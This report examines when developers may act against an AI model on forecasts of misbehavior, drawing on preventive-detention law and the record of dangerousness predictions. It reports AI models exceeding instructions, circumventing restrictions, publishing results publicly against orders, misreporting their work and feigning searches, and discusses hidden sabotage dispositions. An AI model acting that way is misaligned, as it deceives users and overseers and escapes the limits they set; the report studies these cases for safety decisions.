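# Acting against an AI model for misbehavior it is only predicted to commit

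## What does it mean to act on a forecast of misbehavior?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of its safety standard, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Tests had shown that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), but OpenAI had not yet released it to the public. OpenAI was acting on a forecast, which is an estimate of whether or how often a model will misbehave. How good does such a forecast have to be before a developer or a regulator may act on it, and how far may they go?

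An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from its weights, a very large collection of numbers that the developer adjusts by training the program on examples and feedback. Developers don't write this behavior line by line, so they learn what a model will do largely by testing it. This report concerns language models, which take in and produce text. When a developer connects one to tools such as a web browser or a command line, it can use them to send messages, edit files and run programs, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users, for example by deceiving them or exceeding its permissions.

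### Capability, tendency and act

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that a laboratory about to release a model needs to know how the model is likely to behave as well as what it can do. An alignment test measures how a model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do. Researchers often call such a tendency a "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also distinguishes it from what a system can do.

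A model that writes software may have the capability to write a convincing report of checks it never ran. Its tendency is whether, and how often, it writes such reports when a job goes badly. If testers give it an impossible job and it reports success, the false report is an act in a test, and it does no damage because the testers know the job was impossible. If a customer receives the same report and puts broken software into use, the report is an act in the world. Testers see only the acts in the test. They infer a tendency from those acts, then use it to forecast acts in the world, and they can be wrong at either step.

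Capabilities and tendencies also need different arithmetic. With a capability, more never hurts. The standard formula, which comes from the theory of educational and psychological testing, gives the probability that a system of ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $b$ as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets its steepness. A tendency, by contrast, can be too strong or too weak for the task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves:

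$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and $A$ scales the peak of the hill-shaped curve to 1. One example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The second option is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), and a system can fail to choose it by taking too much risk or too little.

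An alignment test cannot always score a model better for showing less of a tendency that worries developers. A model with too little initiative gives up at every obstacle and hands the work back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model with the opposite fault. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way past it, where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. But persistence was also what OpenAI wanted from the model, which it had designed to work alone for very long periods and which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

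A model's tendency to misbehave varies with its circumstances. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers models dangerous tools and records whether they use them, found low rates of misuse for some models under standard conditions, such as 2.2% for OpenAI's o3 and 7.8% for its o4-mini. Under added pressure, rates for such low-scoring models rose as high as 59.3%. Each figure presumably describes a tendency only under the conditions tested, so a forecast has to rest on assumptions about which conditions the model will meet. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly object that a single average depends on the mix of situations in a test, and that many existing tests have a model say what it would do when nothing is at stake.

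A model's misbehavior during a test can have effects outside the test. During one internal evaluation that OpenAI describes, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It also published them on a public code-sharing site, and outsiders picked up the method and used it.

Developers use several kinds of tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists static evals (prepared tests for known risks), monitoring of the model during training and in use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers stress the model to find where its alignment fails.

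### The measures, from mildest to severest

A developer that gets a bad forecast has more choices than release or no release. In rough order of severity:

1. Closer monitoring: the model stays in use, while people or other programs watch more of what it does and can interrupt it.
2. Restricted access: the developer limits who may use the model, for what purposes, or with which tools and permissions.
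3. Retraining: the developer changes the weights to weaken the unwanted tendency, then tests the model again.
4. Shelving: the developer does not release the model, though its own staff may go on studying it.
5. Shutdown with the weights kept: nobody runs the model, but the developer could start it again.
6. Deletion: the developer destroys every copy of the weights, and nobody can bring the model back.

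The order is rough because severity depends on who bears it. Customers lose more when a developer shelves a model than when it retrains one, yet retraining alters the model itself and shelving leaves it as it was. Deletion differs from the rest in that no later evidence can undo it. (A developer can reverse retraining too, provided it saved the old weights.)

Developers also combine measures. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, added a monitor that could halt a session, and then restored limited access. The company had more than a forecast, since the model had already done things that earlier tests failed to catch. Many real decisions will likewise rest on both a record of minor misconduct and a forecast of something worse.

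### Rates and hidden dispositions

Some forecasts state a rate over many uses. If a model misbehaves in 1 task out of 100,000 and handles a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten incidents a day. The developer can be almost certain that incidents will happen and must decide whether ten a day is tolerable, which depends on what they are. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, at a rate of about 35 per 100,000 in ordinary ChatGPT use. At a million replies a day, that would be about 350 small deceptions, which make the defect worth fixing but hardly justify shutting the model down.

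Rates are useful because people can check them. Deployment simulation, a method that Williams and colleagues study, replays real past conversations with an unreleased model. The researchers keep each conversation up to a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. That count is the forecast, and after release they compare it with the same count on real traffic.

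Jones, Tong and colleagues observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test request will elicit the unwanted behavior, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen across as many as a thousand times more requests.

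Without some such extrapolation, rare failures go undetected. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. If conversations are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure is $1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or a little under 10%. But a model that holds a million conversations a day would produce that failure about every ten days.

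Other forecasts concern a hidden disposition. For example, a model might behave well in every ordinary conversation but sabotage its developer's security if it had the access and believed it was unobserved. That situation may arise once or never. It does not occur in ordinary traffic, so sampling more of that traffic will do little to improve the forecast. If a forecaster puts the chance of such a disposition at 5%, that figure measures their uncertainty about what the model is like, not the share of tasks in which it will commit sabotage. If the disposition exists, every running copy has it, so the failures may occur together rather than being spread over the year like the ten daily incidents.

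The term "false positive" fits a forecast about a hidden disposition much better than a forecast of a rate. A false positive is a case flagged as dangerous that would have done no harm. If a model is flagged for a hidden disposition to commit sabotage, it either would have done so or would not, so the flag is right or wrong. But suppose a developer forecasts 10 incidents per million tasks and the true figure turns out to be 2. The forecast was five times the true rate, but incidents still occurred. Calling it a false positive makes sense only if someone has set a threshold, say 5 per million, and flagged every model with a forecast above it. The flag is then false relative to that threshold, but it would have been correct if the threshold had been 1 per million.

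### What a flag is worth

For forecasts of a yes-or-no kind, four quantities matter. The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait in question before any test; here, the share of models that are dangerous. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that the test flags all the same. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that really are dangerous, and it is the one a decision-maker with a flagged model most needs. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects them:

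$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

A test that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, missing 10, and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged models would be dangerous.

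People tend to find this surprising, because "90% sensitivity" sounds like "90% likely to be dangerous". The two are different fractions: the first takes the dangerous models as its whole and the second takes the flagged ones. Harmless models are so numerous in the example that a small share of them outnumbers nearly all of the dangerous ones. Changing one number at a time shows which of them does the work:

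| Base rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% |

Even perfect sensitivity barely raises the probability that a flagged model would misbehave. Fewer false alarms or a higher base rate would raise it a lot. But the base rate is the number that testers of AI models are least able to look up, because developers have built few models that resemble the newest ones, and a disposition that has never appeared in behavior is hard to count.

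The flag is still useful. It raised the probability of danger from 1% to 15%, while a model that passes the same test has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous (10 out of 9,415). A 15% chance of serious harm might justify monitoring a model more closely but not deleting it. A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's, in which case two flags would raise the probability to about 77%. If both tests tend to make the same errors, the second flag adds little.

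### Why compare a model with a detained person?

Courts and legislatures have long faced a similar choice about people. Preventive detention means confining a person to prevent future harm, not to punish a past offense. In New Zealand, for example, people who have finished a prison sentence can be held in a secure residence inside a prison's perimeter if they still pose a very high risk of serious sexual or violent offending. Milder measures include a duty to report to a police station or a ban on travel outside a region. These decisions often rely on a dangerousness assessment, a clinical or statistical judgment of how likely a person is to commit serious harm. Bayes' rule applies to this assessment exactly as it does to a test of a model.

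Courts and developers also make similar errors. Everybody learns of a court's mistake when it releases someone who then kills, but not when it confines someone who would have hurt nobody, because the confinement would explain the absence of harm either way. A developer that shelves a model on a false alarm has much the same difficulty discovering its mistake. From its experience, the law can offer explicit rules about who must prove what, and research on how often forecasts about people came true.

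A model differs from a detained person in ways that affect how far the law's answers apply to it. Its developer can run many copies of it at once. Testers can put it through the same situation thousands of times from the same starting point, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient. A company owns it. It is also uncertain whether a model has moral status, meaning whether its treatment matters for its own sake.

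## When may the law confine a person for what they might do?

In American law, a prediction that someone is dangerous is rarely enough to justify locking them up. The Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty "without due process of law". Judges read those words as requiring fair procedure and as limiting what the government may do even when its procedure is fair. In six cases between 1979 and 2002, the Supreme Court worked out what the government needs besides danger and how strong its proof must be.

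### Six American cases

Between 1969 and 1975, Texas committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals ten times. In December 1975 police arrested him for threatening his mother, and she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He admitted he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he was, and the jury agreed. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how convincing such evidence must be to commit someone.

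The justices treated a standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error between the two sides. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), so the parties share the risk about equally. A criminal court may convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so society bears nearly all of the risk. For commitment to a mental hospital, the Court chose a standard in between, "clear and convincing" evidence. It reasoned that splitting the risk equally would be unfair because a mistaken confinement could harm the patient much more than a mistaken release could harm the state.

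The Court didn't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because, it said, commitment isn't punishment, and doctors and relatives keep watching the patient and can get a mistake corrected. It added that an ill person whom a court declines to commit goes without treatment. It also doubted that a state could ever prove to the criminal standard that somebody was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, because psychiatric diagnosis is so fallible. But if nobody can be sure who is dangerous, a state might just as well conclude that it should confine fewer people. About a dozen American jurisdictions already used the criminal standard in 1979, so it presumably didn't make commitment impossible. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a later critique of the decision, argues that the Court should have required that standard everywhere.

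The government can confine a person more easily when he has already committed a crime. In September 1975 a man named Jones tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C., an offense with a maximum sentence of one year. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a mental hospital. After more than a year of confinement he asked to be released or given a civil commitment hearing, at which the government would have needed clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, in *Jones v. United States* (1983). The majority reasoned that the verdict had already established that Jones committed a criminal act because of mental illness, and that Congress could reasonably infer that such a person was still ill and dangerous. A preponderance of the evidence was enough, and Jones had to show that he had recovered. The one-year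 maximum didn't limit his confinement, because the hospital was holding him for treatment and public safety, and nobody could predict how long he would need.

Jones objected that Congress had cited no evidence that mentally ill people who commit one crime are likely to commit more. The majority replied that when the science is uncertain, courts should defer to a legislature's reasonable judgments. So the weak forecast again helped the government. A developer's case against an AI model is likewise stronger if the model has already misbehaved, but *Jones* shows that a small act can support a very long confinement.

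*United States v. Salerno* (1987) concerned defendants with no mental disorder. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allowed federal judges to jail defendants before trial because they were dangerous, even if they were unlikely to flee. In 1986 prosecutors charged Anthony Salerno, the alleged boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, an alleged captain. The indictment listed 35 acts of racketeering, including conspiracy to commit murder. Much of the evidence came from wiretapped conversations, which Cafaro dismissed as "tough talk". The trial judge ordered both men held. An appeals court struck the law down, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three.

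The Act applies only to people arrested for certain serious crimes. Prosecutors must show probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the defendant committed the crime. They must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people. The defendant may have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal at once. Another statute limits how long the government can take to bring the case to trial.

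The majority relied heavily on these limits and said much less about whether judges can tell who is dangerous. Quoting an earlier case, it said there is "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct". The Court had also let psychiatrists make such predictions at death-penalty hearings, in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). Because Salerno and Cafaro had challenged the law as a whole, the Court needed to find only that some detentions under it would be valid.

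Louisiana's law had far fewer limits. In 1984 a court there found Terry Foucha not guilty by reason of insanity after a burglary in which he fired a gun. He had probably suffered from a temporary psychosis brought on by drugs. Four years later a hospital panel found no sign of mental illness and recommended his release. One of the doctors who then examined him testified that he had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not consider a mental disease, and had got into several fights at the hospital. The doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha was safe. The judge sent him back to the hospital because Louisiana required him to prove that he wasn't dangerous.

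In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Foucha by five votes to four. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that a state could hold somebody like Foucha only while he was both mentally ill and dangerous. White contrasted the case with *Salerno*, where the government had to prove the danger and the detention had a time limit. The testimony about Foucha was only that he might hurt someone, not that he would. If he had assaulted other patients, the state could prosecute him. White wrote that detaining him indefinitely instead would be "only a step away from substituting confinements for dangerousness for our present system".

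Foucha won mainly because Louisiana didn't claim that he was still mentally ill, so it no longer had grounds to keep him in a mental hospital. But the Court also objected that the state had put the burden of proof on him, which meant he would lose if the evidence was insufficient. A tester who can't certify that an AI model is safe is in much the same position as Foucha's doctor. Unless the developer knows who bears the burden of proof, it can't tell whether the tester's doubts justify acting against the model.

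Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed in *Foucha*, thought that a state might be able to hold a sane but dangerous acquittee under a narrower law. *Insanity Acquittees with Resolved Substance-Induced Psychosis* (2023) describes a 2022 Louisiana case in which a trial court, following *Foucha*, ordered a man's release despite clear and convincing evidence that he was still dangerous. The Jefferson Parish District Attorney (2023) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule *Foucha* or at least modify it substantially.

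A 1994 Kansas law covers "sexually violent predators", meaning people who have been charged with sexual violence and have a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that makes them likely to commit more. It defines a mental abnormality as a condition that affects a person's emotions or will and predisposes them to sexually violent crimes. This definition is nearly circular, because the crimes help define the disorder that supposedly explains them.

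Kansas first used the law against Leroy Hendricks, who was about to leave prison. He admitted that he had molested children whenever he was free, and testified that he couldn't control the urge under stress and that only his death was sure to stop him. A jury found beyond a reasonable doubt that he met the law's definition. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his commitment by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that danger alone ordinarily doesn't justify indefinite commitment, but that a state may commit someone if it also proves a further factor, such as an abnormality that makes the danger hard to control. The state didn't have to use a psychiatric term for the abnormality. It also didn't need to have a treatment available, just as it wouldn't need a cure to quarantine someone with a contagious disease. Kansas did have to prove its case again every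 year, beyond a reasonable doubt.

In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that to confine a sexual offender for what he might do, a state must prove that he has "serious difficulty in controlling behavior". Michael Crane had exposed himself to a tanning salon attendant and, half an hour later, grabbed a video-store clerk and threatened to rape her. Psychologists diagnosed exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder, but the state's own experts agreed that he could control himself to some degree. The Kansas Supreme Court had required proof that he could not control his dangerous behavior. The U.S. Supreme Court required less, but the difficulty must still be enough to distinguish the person from an ordinary repeat offender. A diagnosis alone might not do that, since by an estimate the Court cited, 40 to 60 percent of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial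 personality disorder.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, asked why control should matter, since a man with full self-control who delusionally believes that every woman he meets is inviting his advances is obviously dangerous too. He seems right about the danger. But the majority wanted to stop states from using commitment to replace criminal law, which holds people responsible for their choices and tries to deter crime. The distinction between commitment and criminal law gives little guidance about an AI model, because no criminal court can try one.

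### Is "regulation" just punishment under another name?

If the detention in *Salerno* had been punishment, the government would have needed to convict the two men first. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority, called it "regulatory" instead. He asked whether Congress had meant to punish and, if not, whether the detention served another purpose and was excessive for that purpose. He concluded that Congress had wanted to prevent crimes by people on bail, and that the detention wasn't excessive because the law limited it to serious charges, restricted its length and required detainees to be housed apart from convicts where practicable.

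Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the majority could make any punishment constitutional by relabeling it. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime and that much violent crime happens at night, and then imposing a dusk-to-dawn curfew on the unemployed. Because Congress had a legitimate aim and didn't mean to punish them, Marshall argued, the curfew would be mere regulation under the majority's reasoning.

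The majority could have answered that a curfew on millions of people who face no charges is excessive, while detaining a few defendants on serious charges isn't. That answer depends on how judges measure excess, and Rehnquist expressly declined to say how long a detention would have to last before it became punishment.

Marshall's other main argument concerned the presumption of innocence. If a jury acquits a defendant whom a judge has found dangerous, the government must release him, even though he is as dangerous as before. Yet the law presumed him just as innocent before the trial, when the government could jail him. An unproved charge therefore determines whether he can be held. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed, writing that if the evidence of imminent danger is strong enough to justify emergency detention, it should be enough whether or not the person has been charged.

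Rehnquist replied that the government already detained many people without convicting them. He cited enemy aliens in wartime, mentally ill people who endanger the public, juveniles who have been arrested, and defendants who might flee or threaten witnesses. Liberty was still the rule, he said, and the Act was a "carefully limited exception". Congress had also found that people arrested for these crimes were far more likely than others to commit dangerous acts afterward. If so, the base rate of danger is higher among people charged with these crimes, and a judge's finding of danger is more likely to be correct. A charge is weak evidence of what a particular defendant will do, but requiring one also stops the government from searching the whole population for dangerous people.

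Marshall found the history of the case disturbing. The government had told the courts that Cafaro was too dangerous to release, but it consented to his release on bail when he agreed to become an informant.

Critics brought a similar charge against the Kansas law, under which confinement began just as a prison sentence ended. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, accepted that a state could confine people like Hendricks, according to a case summary from LSU Law. But Kansas had evaluated Hendricks only when he was released, and Breyer worried that the law was really adding a new penalty for an old crime. Steven Shapiro, the ACLU's legal director, argued in the organization's *Supreme Court Upholds Kansas "Sexual Predator" Law* that states should give repeat sexual offenders long prison terms rather than misuse mental hospitals.

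### Europe looks behind the label

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, gives a closed list of grounds on which a state may detain someone. For example, a state may detain people after a criminal court has convicted them, because they are of "unsound mind", or when it reasonably considers detention necessary to stop them from committing an offense. The list doesn't include general dangerousness. The European Court of Human Rights also reads the ground of preventing an offense narrowly, requiring the state to have a specific offense in view. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), the court accepted that police could hold football supporters for about seven hours to keep them out of a brawl that was under way.

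Germany has long gone much further by letting courts add preventive detention to the prison sentences of serious offenders. The detention starts when the sentence ends and is based on the danger they pose rather than on guilt. The Local reported that one detainee, whom the courts call M., had at least seven convictions, including one for attempted murder. When a court ordered his detention in 1986, the law capped it at ten years. In 1998 parliament removed the cap, even for people already in detention, and the courts kept M. detained after his ten years were up.

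In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that M.'s extra years of detention violated Article 5. His conviction could not justify them, because the court that convicted him had no power to order them. The crimes the state feared he would commit could not justify them either, because they were not "sufficiently concrete and specific", as DW reported in *Preventive detention* (2009).

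Germany also argued, much as the United States had in *Salerno*, that preventive detention was not a penalty. The judges looked at how Germany held M., who lived in an ordinary prison with a few extra privileges and little therapy designed for people in his position. They decided that his detention was a penalty whatever German law called it, so Germany had broken the Convention's rule against imposing a heavier penalty than the law allowed at the time of the crime. The Court confirmed its view in three more cases, as Merkel noted in *Retrospective Preventive Detention in Germany* (2011).

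On May 4, 2011, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the whole system of preventive detention was unconstitutional. The court reasoned that detainees have already served their punishment and are held to protect other people, so their confinement must differ clearly from prison. Detention had to be a last resort. The state had to offer intensive, individual therapy and begin it during the prison sentence, so that detention might never become necessary. Detainees had to live apart from prisoners and get help in exercising their rights, and a court had to review each case at least once a year. The legislature had until the end of May 2013 to comply. In the meantime, courts could prolong detention retrospectively only for people who had a mental disorder and posed a high risk of the most serious violent or sexual crimes.

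*Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018) tested the new system. In 1997, when he was 19, Ilnseher murdered a woman who was out jogging. He served a ten-year sentence under juvenile law, which at the time of his crime did not allow preventive detention afterward. German courts ordered it anyway under a later statute, after experts diagnosed sexual sadism. From June 2013 he was held in a new center with its own therapeutic staff. The Grand Chamber, the European Court's highest panel, ruled that holding him there was lawful as the detention of a person of unsound mind. It also ruled that his detention was no longer a penalty, because its purpose and conditions had become mainly therapeutic.

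Under the European approach, a government that wants to keep people confined has to offer them treatment. *Hendricks* allowed Kansas to detain a man for whom it had no treatment, but a German detainee in the same position would have a strong claim to release. Critics can still fairly object that Ilnseher remained locked up under an order that the law had not allowed when he committed his crime.

### England's indeterminate sentences

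In April 2005, England and Wales introduced a sentence called imprisonment for public protection, or IPP. It applied to adults convicted of a listed violent or sexual offense that carried a maximum sentence of ten years or more. The judge had to impose an IPP if they found that the offender posed a significant risk of serious harm to the public through further listed offenses, unless the case called for a life sentence. If the offender had an earlier conviction for a listed offense, the judge had to assume that this risk existed unless that would be unreasonable.

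The sentence began with a minimum term as punishment, which in some cases was less than a year. After that, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that public protection no longer required confinement. So the state didn't have to prove that prisoners were still dangerous, and in practice they had to show that they had become safe.

The government had expected about 900 people to receive the sentence, but courts imposed it on more than 8,700. The Parole Board usually wanted to see that a prisoner had completed courses on, for example, anger or sexual offending, and the prisons didn't have nearly enough places. Three prisoners with minimum terms of two years or less complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the court held that their detention had become arbitrary. The government had justified the sentence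 by the risk they posed, then left them for long periods after their minimum terms without access to the courses that might have reduced that risk. A developer could do something similar to an AI model by shelving it because of predicted misbehavior and then no longer testing it. The prediction would stand indefinitely because no new evidence could appear.

Parliament narrowed the criteria in 2008, giving judges discretion and generally requiring a minimum term of at least two years. It abolished the sentence in December 2012, but only for new cases. People released from an IPP remained under supervision for at least ten years, during which the authorities could recall them to prison. At the end of March 2025, the Ministry of Justice counted about 2,500 people still in prison on an IPP. About 1,000 had never been released, and the rest had been recalled. A parliamentary committee recommended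 in 2022 that courts resentence everyone still serving an IPP, but successive governments refused, citing public safety. A 2024 law shortened the period of supervision, so that for most people it can end after three years.

### Safeguards that recur

These systems all have much the same safeguards, but the strength of those safeguards varies a good deal. In the table, "civil commitment" covers ordinary commitment and the Kansas law. People acquitted by reason of insanity get less protection, since *Jones* allows the state to confine them on a preponderance of the evidence and to put the burden of proof on them at release hearings. The European column combines the Convention's requirements with Germany's stricter ones, and the English column describes the IPP as first enacted.

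| Safeguard | US detention before trial | US civil commitment | European Convention and Germany | England's IPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering fact | Arrest for a listed serious crime, with probable cause | Mental disorder; in Kansas also a charge or conviction and serious difficulty in self-control | Convention: a ground listed in Article 5. Germany: conviction for a serious crime | Conviction for a listed serious offense |
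| Serious harm | Required of the charge; the feared harm is danger to any person or the community | Varies by state; Kansas requires likely sexual violence | Germany: serious physical or psychological harm to victims | Death or serious injury, physical or psychological |
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | At least clear and convincing evidence; beyond a reasonable doubt in Kansas | No single standard; detention for unsound mind needs objective medical evidence | Judge's assessment of "significant risk" |
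| Adversarial hearing | Yes | Yes | Yes, before a court | Yes, at sentencing; the Parole Board decides on release |
| Least restrictive measure | Yes: no conditions of release would be enough | Not settled as a constitutional rule; many states require it | Yes: detention is a last resort | No: the sentence was mandatory once the judge found the risk |
| Periodic review | Immediate appeal and a limit on time before trial | Yes; yearly in Kansas | Convention: at reasonable intervals. Germany: at least yearly | At least every two years after the minimum term |
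| Way out | Acquittal, or conviction and an ordinary sentence | Release once no longer mentally ill or no longer dangerous | Release once no longer dangerous; the state must offer therapy | Release by the Parole Board, though many prisoners could not get the courses they needed |

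## How accurate have predictions of human dangerousness been?

If a person stays locked up, nobody can check a forecast that they would be violent once released. We can only observe what released people did, and released people differ from the rest because judges and doctors tend to release those who seem safer. This is called the selective labels problem, a "label" being the recorded outcome of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where researchers learn whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge let that defendant go. A method that looks accurate for released people may do much worse, or better, for everyone else.

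### Bail judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail in New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss a court date. They wanted to know whether it would choose better than the judges, but it would release some people whom the judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released.

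The outcomes of released defendants can be a poor guide to what jailed defendants with similar records would have done. Suppose two men have identical files, and the judge jails one of them because he made a threat in the courtroom. An algorithm that uses only the file, which doesn't mention the threat, would rate the men as equally risky, and it would probably be wrong.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the differences between judges. Some judges are much more lenient than others, and defendants are assigned to them largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. The court knows how each of the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so the algorithm can pick the ten it ranks as riskiest to jail, and the remaining 80 can be compared with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss court,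 it picked the extra ten better than the stricter judge did. The method can show what would happen if courts jailed more defendants than the lenient judges do, but not if they released people whom even the most lenient judges jail.

The researchers estimated that New York could have cut missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed up to about 42 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. From this they concluded that judges were treating "noise", meaning details that carry no information about risk, as evidence.

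Bail suits this kind of study because judges make many thousands of decisions and the outcome is common. Long-term confinement lacks these advantages, so most of what researchers know about it comes from a few occasions when courts ordered people released for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were.

### Patients whom the courts ordered out

Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a short sentence for assault in New York when the state declared him mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora, a hospital for mentally ill convicts. When his sentence ended in December 1961, the state kept him there because its psychiatrists thought he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him the equal protection of the law, since other patients got a court hearing on that question and he had not. New York then moved 967 patients from Dannemora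 and a second hospital for the criminally insane to 18 civil hospitals. The civil hospitals set up secure wards and gave their staff judo training, according to Monahan's *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*.

The precautions proved largely unnecessary. Steadman reports in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that about 20 percent of the patients assaulted someone, in or out of the hospital, during the next four years. Only 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane. Steadman's team studied a sample of 246 patients in detail, and 121 of them spent time in the community, averaging almost two and a half years. Police arrested 21 of the 121, and courts convicted nine, mostly of misdemeanors. Baxstrom went free in May 1966 after his jury trial, but died the next month during epileptic seizures.

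These figures have limits. The patients were 47 years old on average and had spent about 14 continuous years in hospitals for the criminally insane, and Steadman warned that they were not typical of people then entering such hospitals. Psychiatrists also had not made a formal prediction about each patient, so Steadman treated the refusal to send them to civil hospitals as an implicit prediction.

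He also compared them with 359 other patients whom the psychiatrists at the same two hospitals had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Over four years, 6 percent of the approved patients assaulted someone, against 20 percent of those the psychiatrists had held back. So the psychiatrists had separated a safer group from a less safe one, though perhaps mostly by age, since the approved men were 58 on average when they moved, ten years older than the Baxstrom men.

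In a similar episode in Pennsylvania, a federal court held in 1971 that the state had unconstitutionally committed patients to a maximum-security hospital for the criminally insane, and 586 of them left it. Thornberry and Jacoby, in *The criminally insane*, traced them through hospital and police records and interviews. Within four years of release, 14 percent had assaulted someone in the community. Monahan gives the same percentage for 438 patients, presumably the ones who had left hospital altogether.

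Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at Atascadero State Hospital in California, followed 93 people whom the state had classed as sexually violent predators but had released on technical grounds. They had been through a process much like the one Kansas used against Leroy Hendricks. Padilla expected many of them to offend again. After about five years, police had rearrested six (6.5 percent) for an alleged sexual crime, according to the magazine Reason. Many victims never report sexual crimes, so the true rate was probably higher. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with a law that confines people because they are likely to reoffend.

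Monahan reviewed eight early studies that tested explicit forecasts, including the Baxstrom and Pennsylvania studies. In the most thorough, at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each of almost 600 offenders, gave them a full set of psychological tests and compiled their case histories. Over the next five years, 35 percent of those predicted to be dangerous committed a serious assault, compared with 8 percent of the others. The team could clearly tell higher-risk offenders from lower-risk ones, but it was wrong about roughly two-thirds of the people it called dangerous.

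Other predictions were less accurate. California's prison department labeled one in five of its parolees "potentially aggressive" based on their histories and psychiatric reports. In the following year, 3.1 per 1,000 of them committed a violent crime, compared with 2.8 per 1,000 of the rest. Monahan counted 326 wrong identifications for every correct one. In New York, pairs of psychiatrists assessed criminal defendants who were mentally unfit to stand trial and judged 60 percent of them dangerous. Over three years, police rearrested 14 percent of the "dangerous" group for violent crimes and 16 percent of the others.

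### Barefoot v. Estelle

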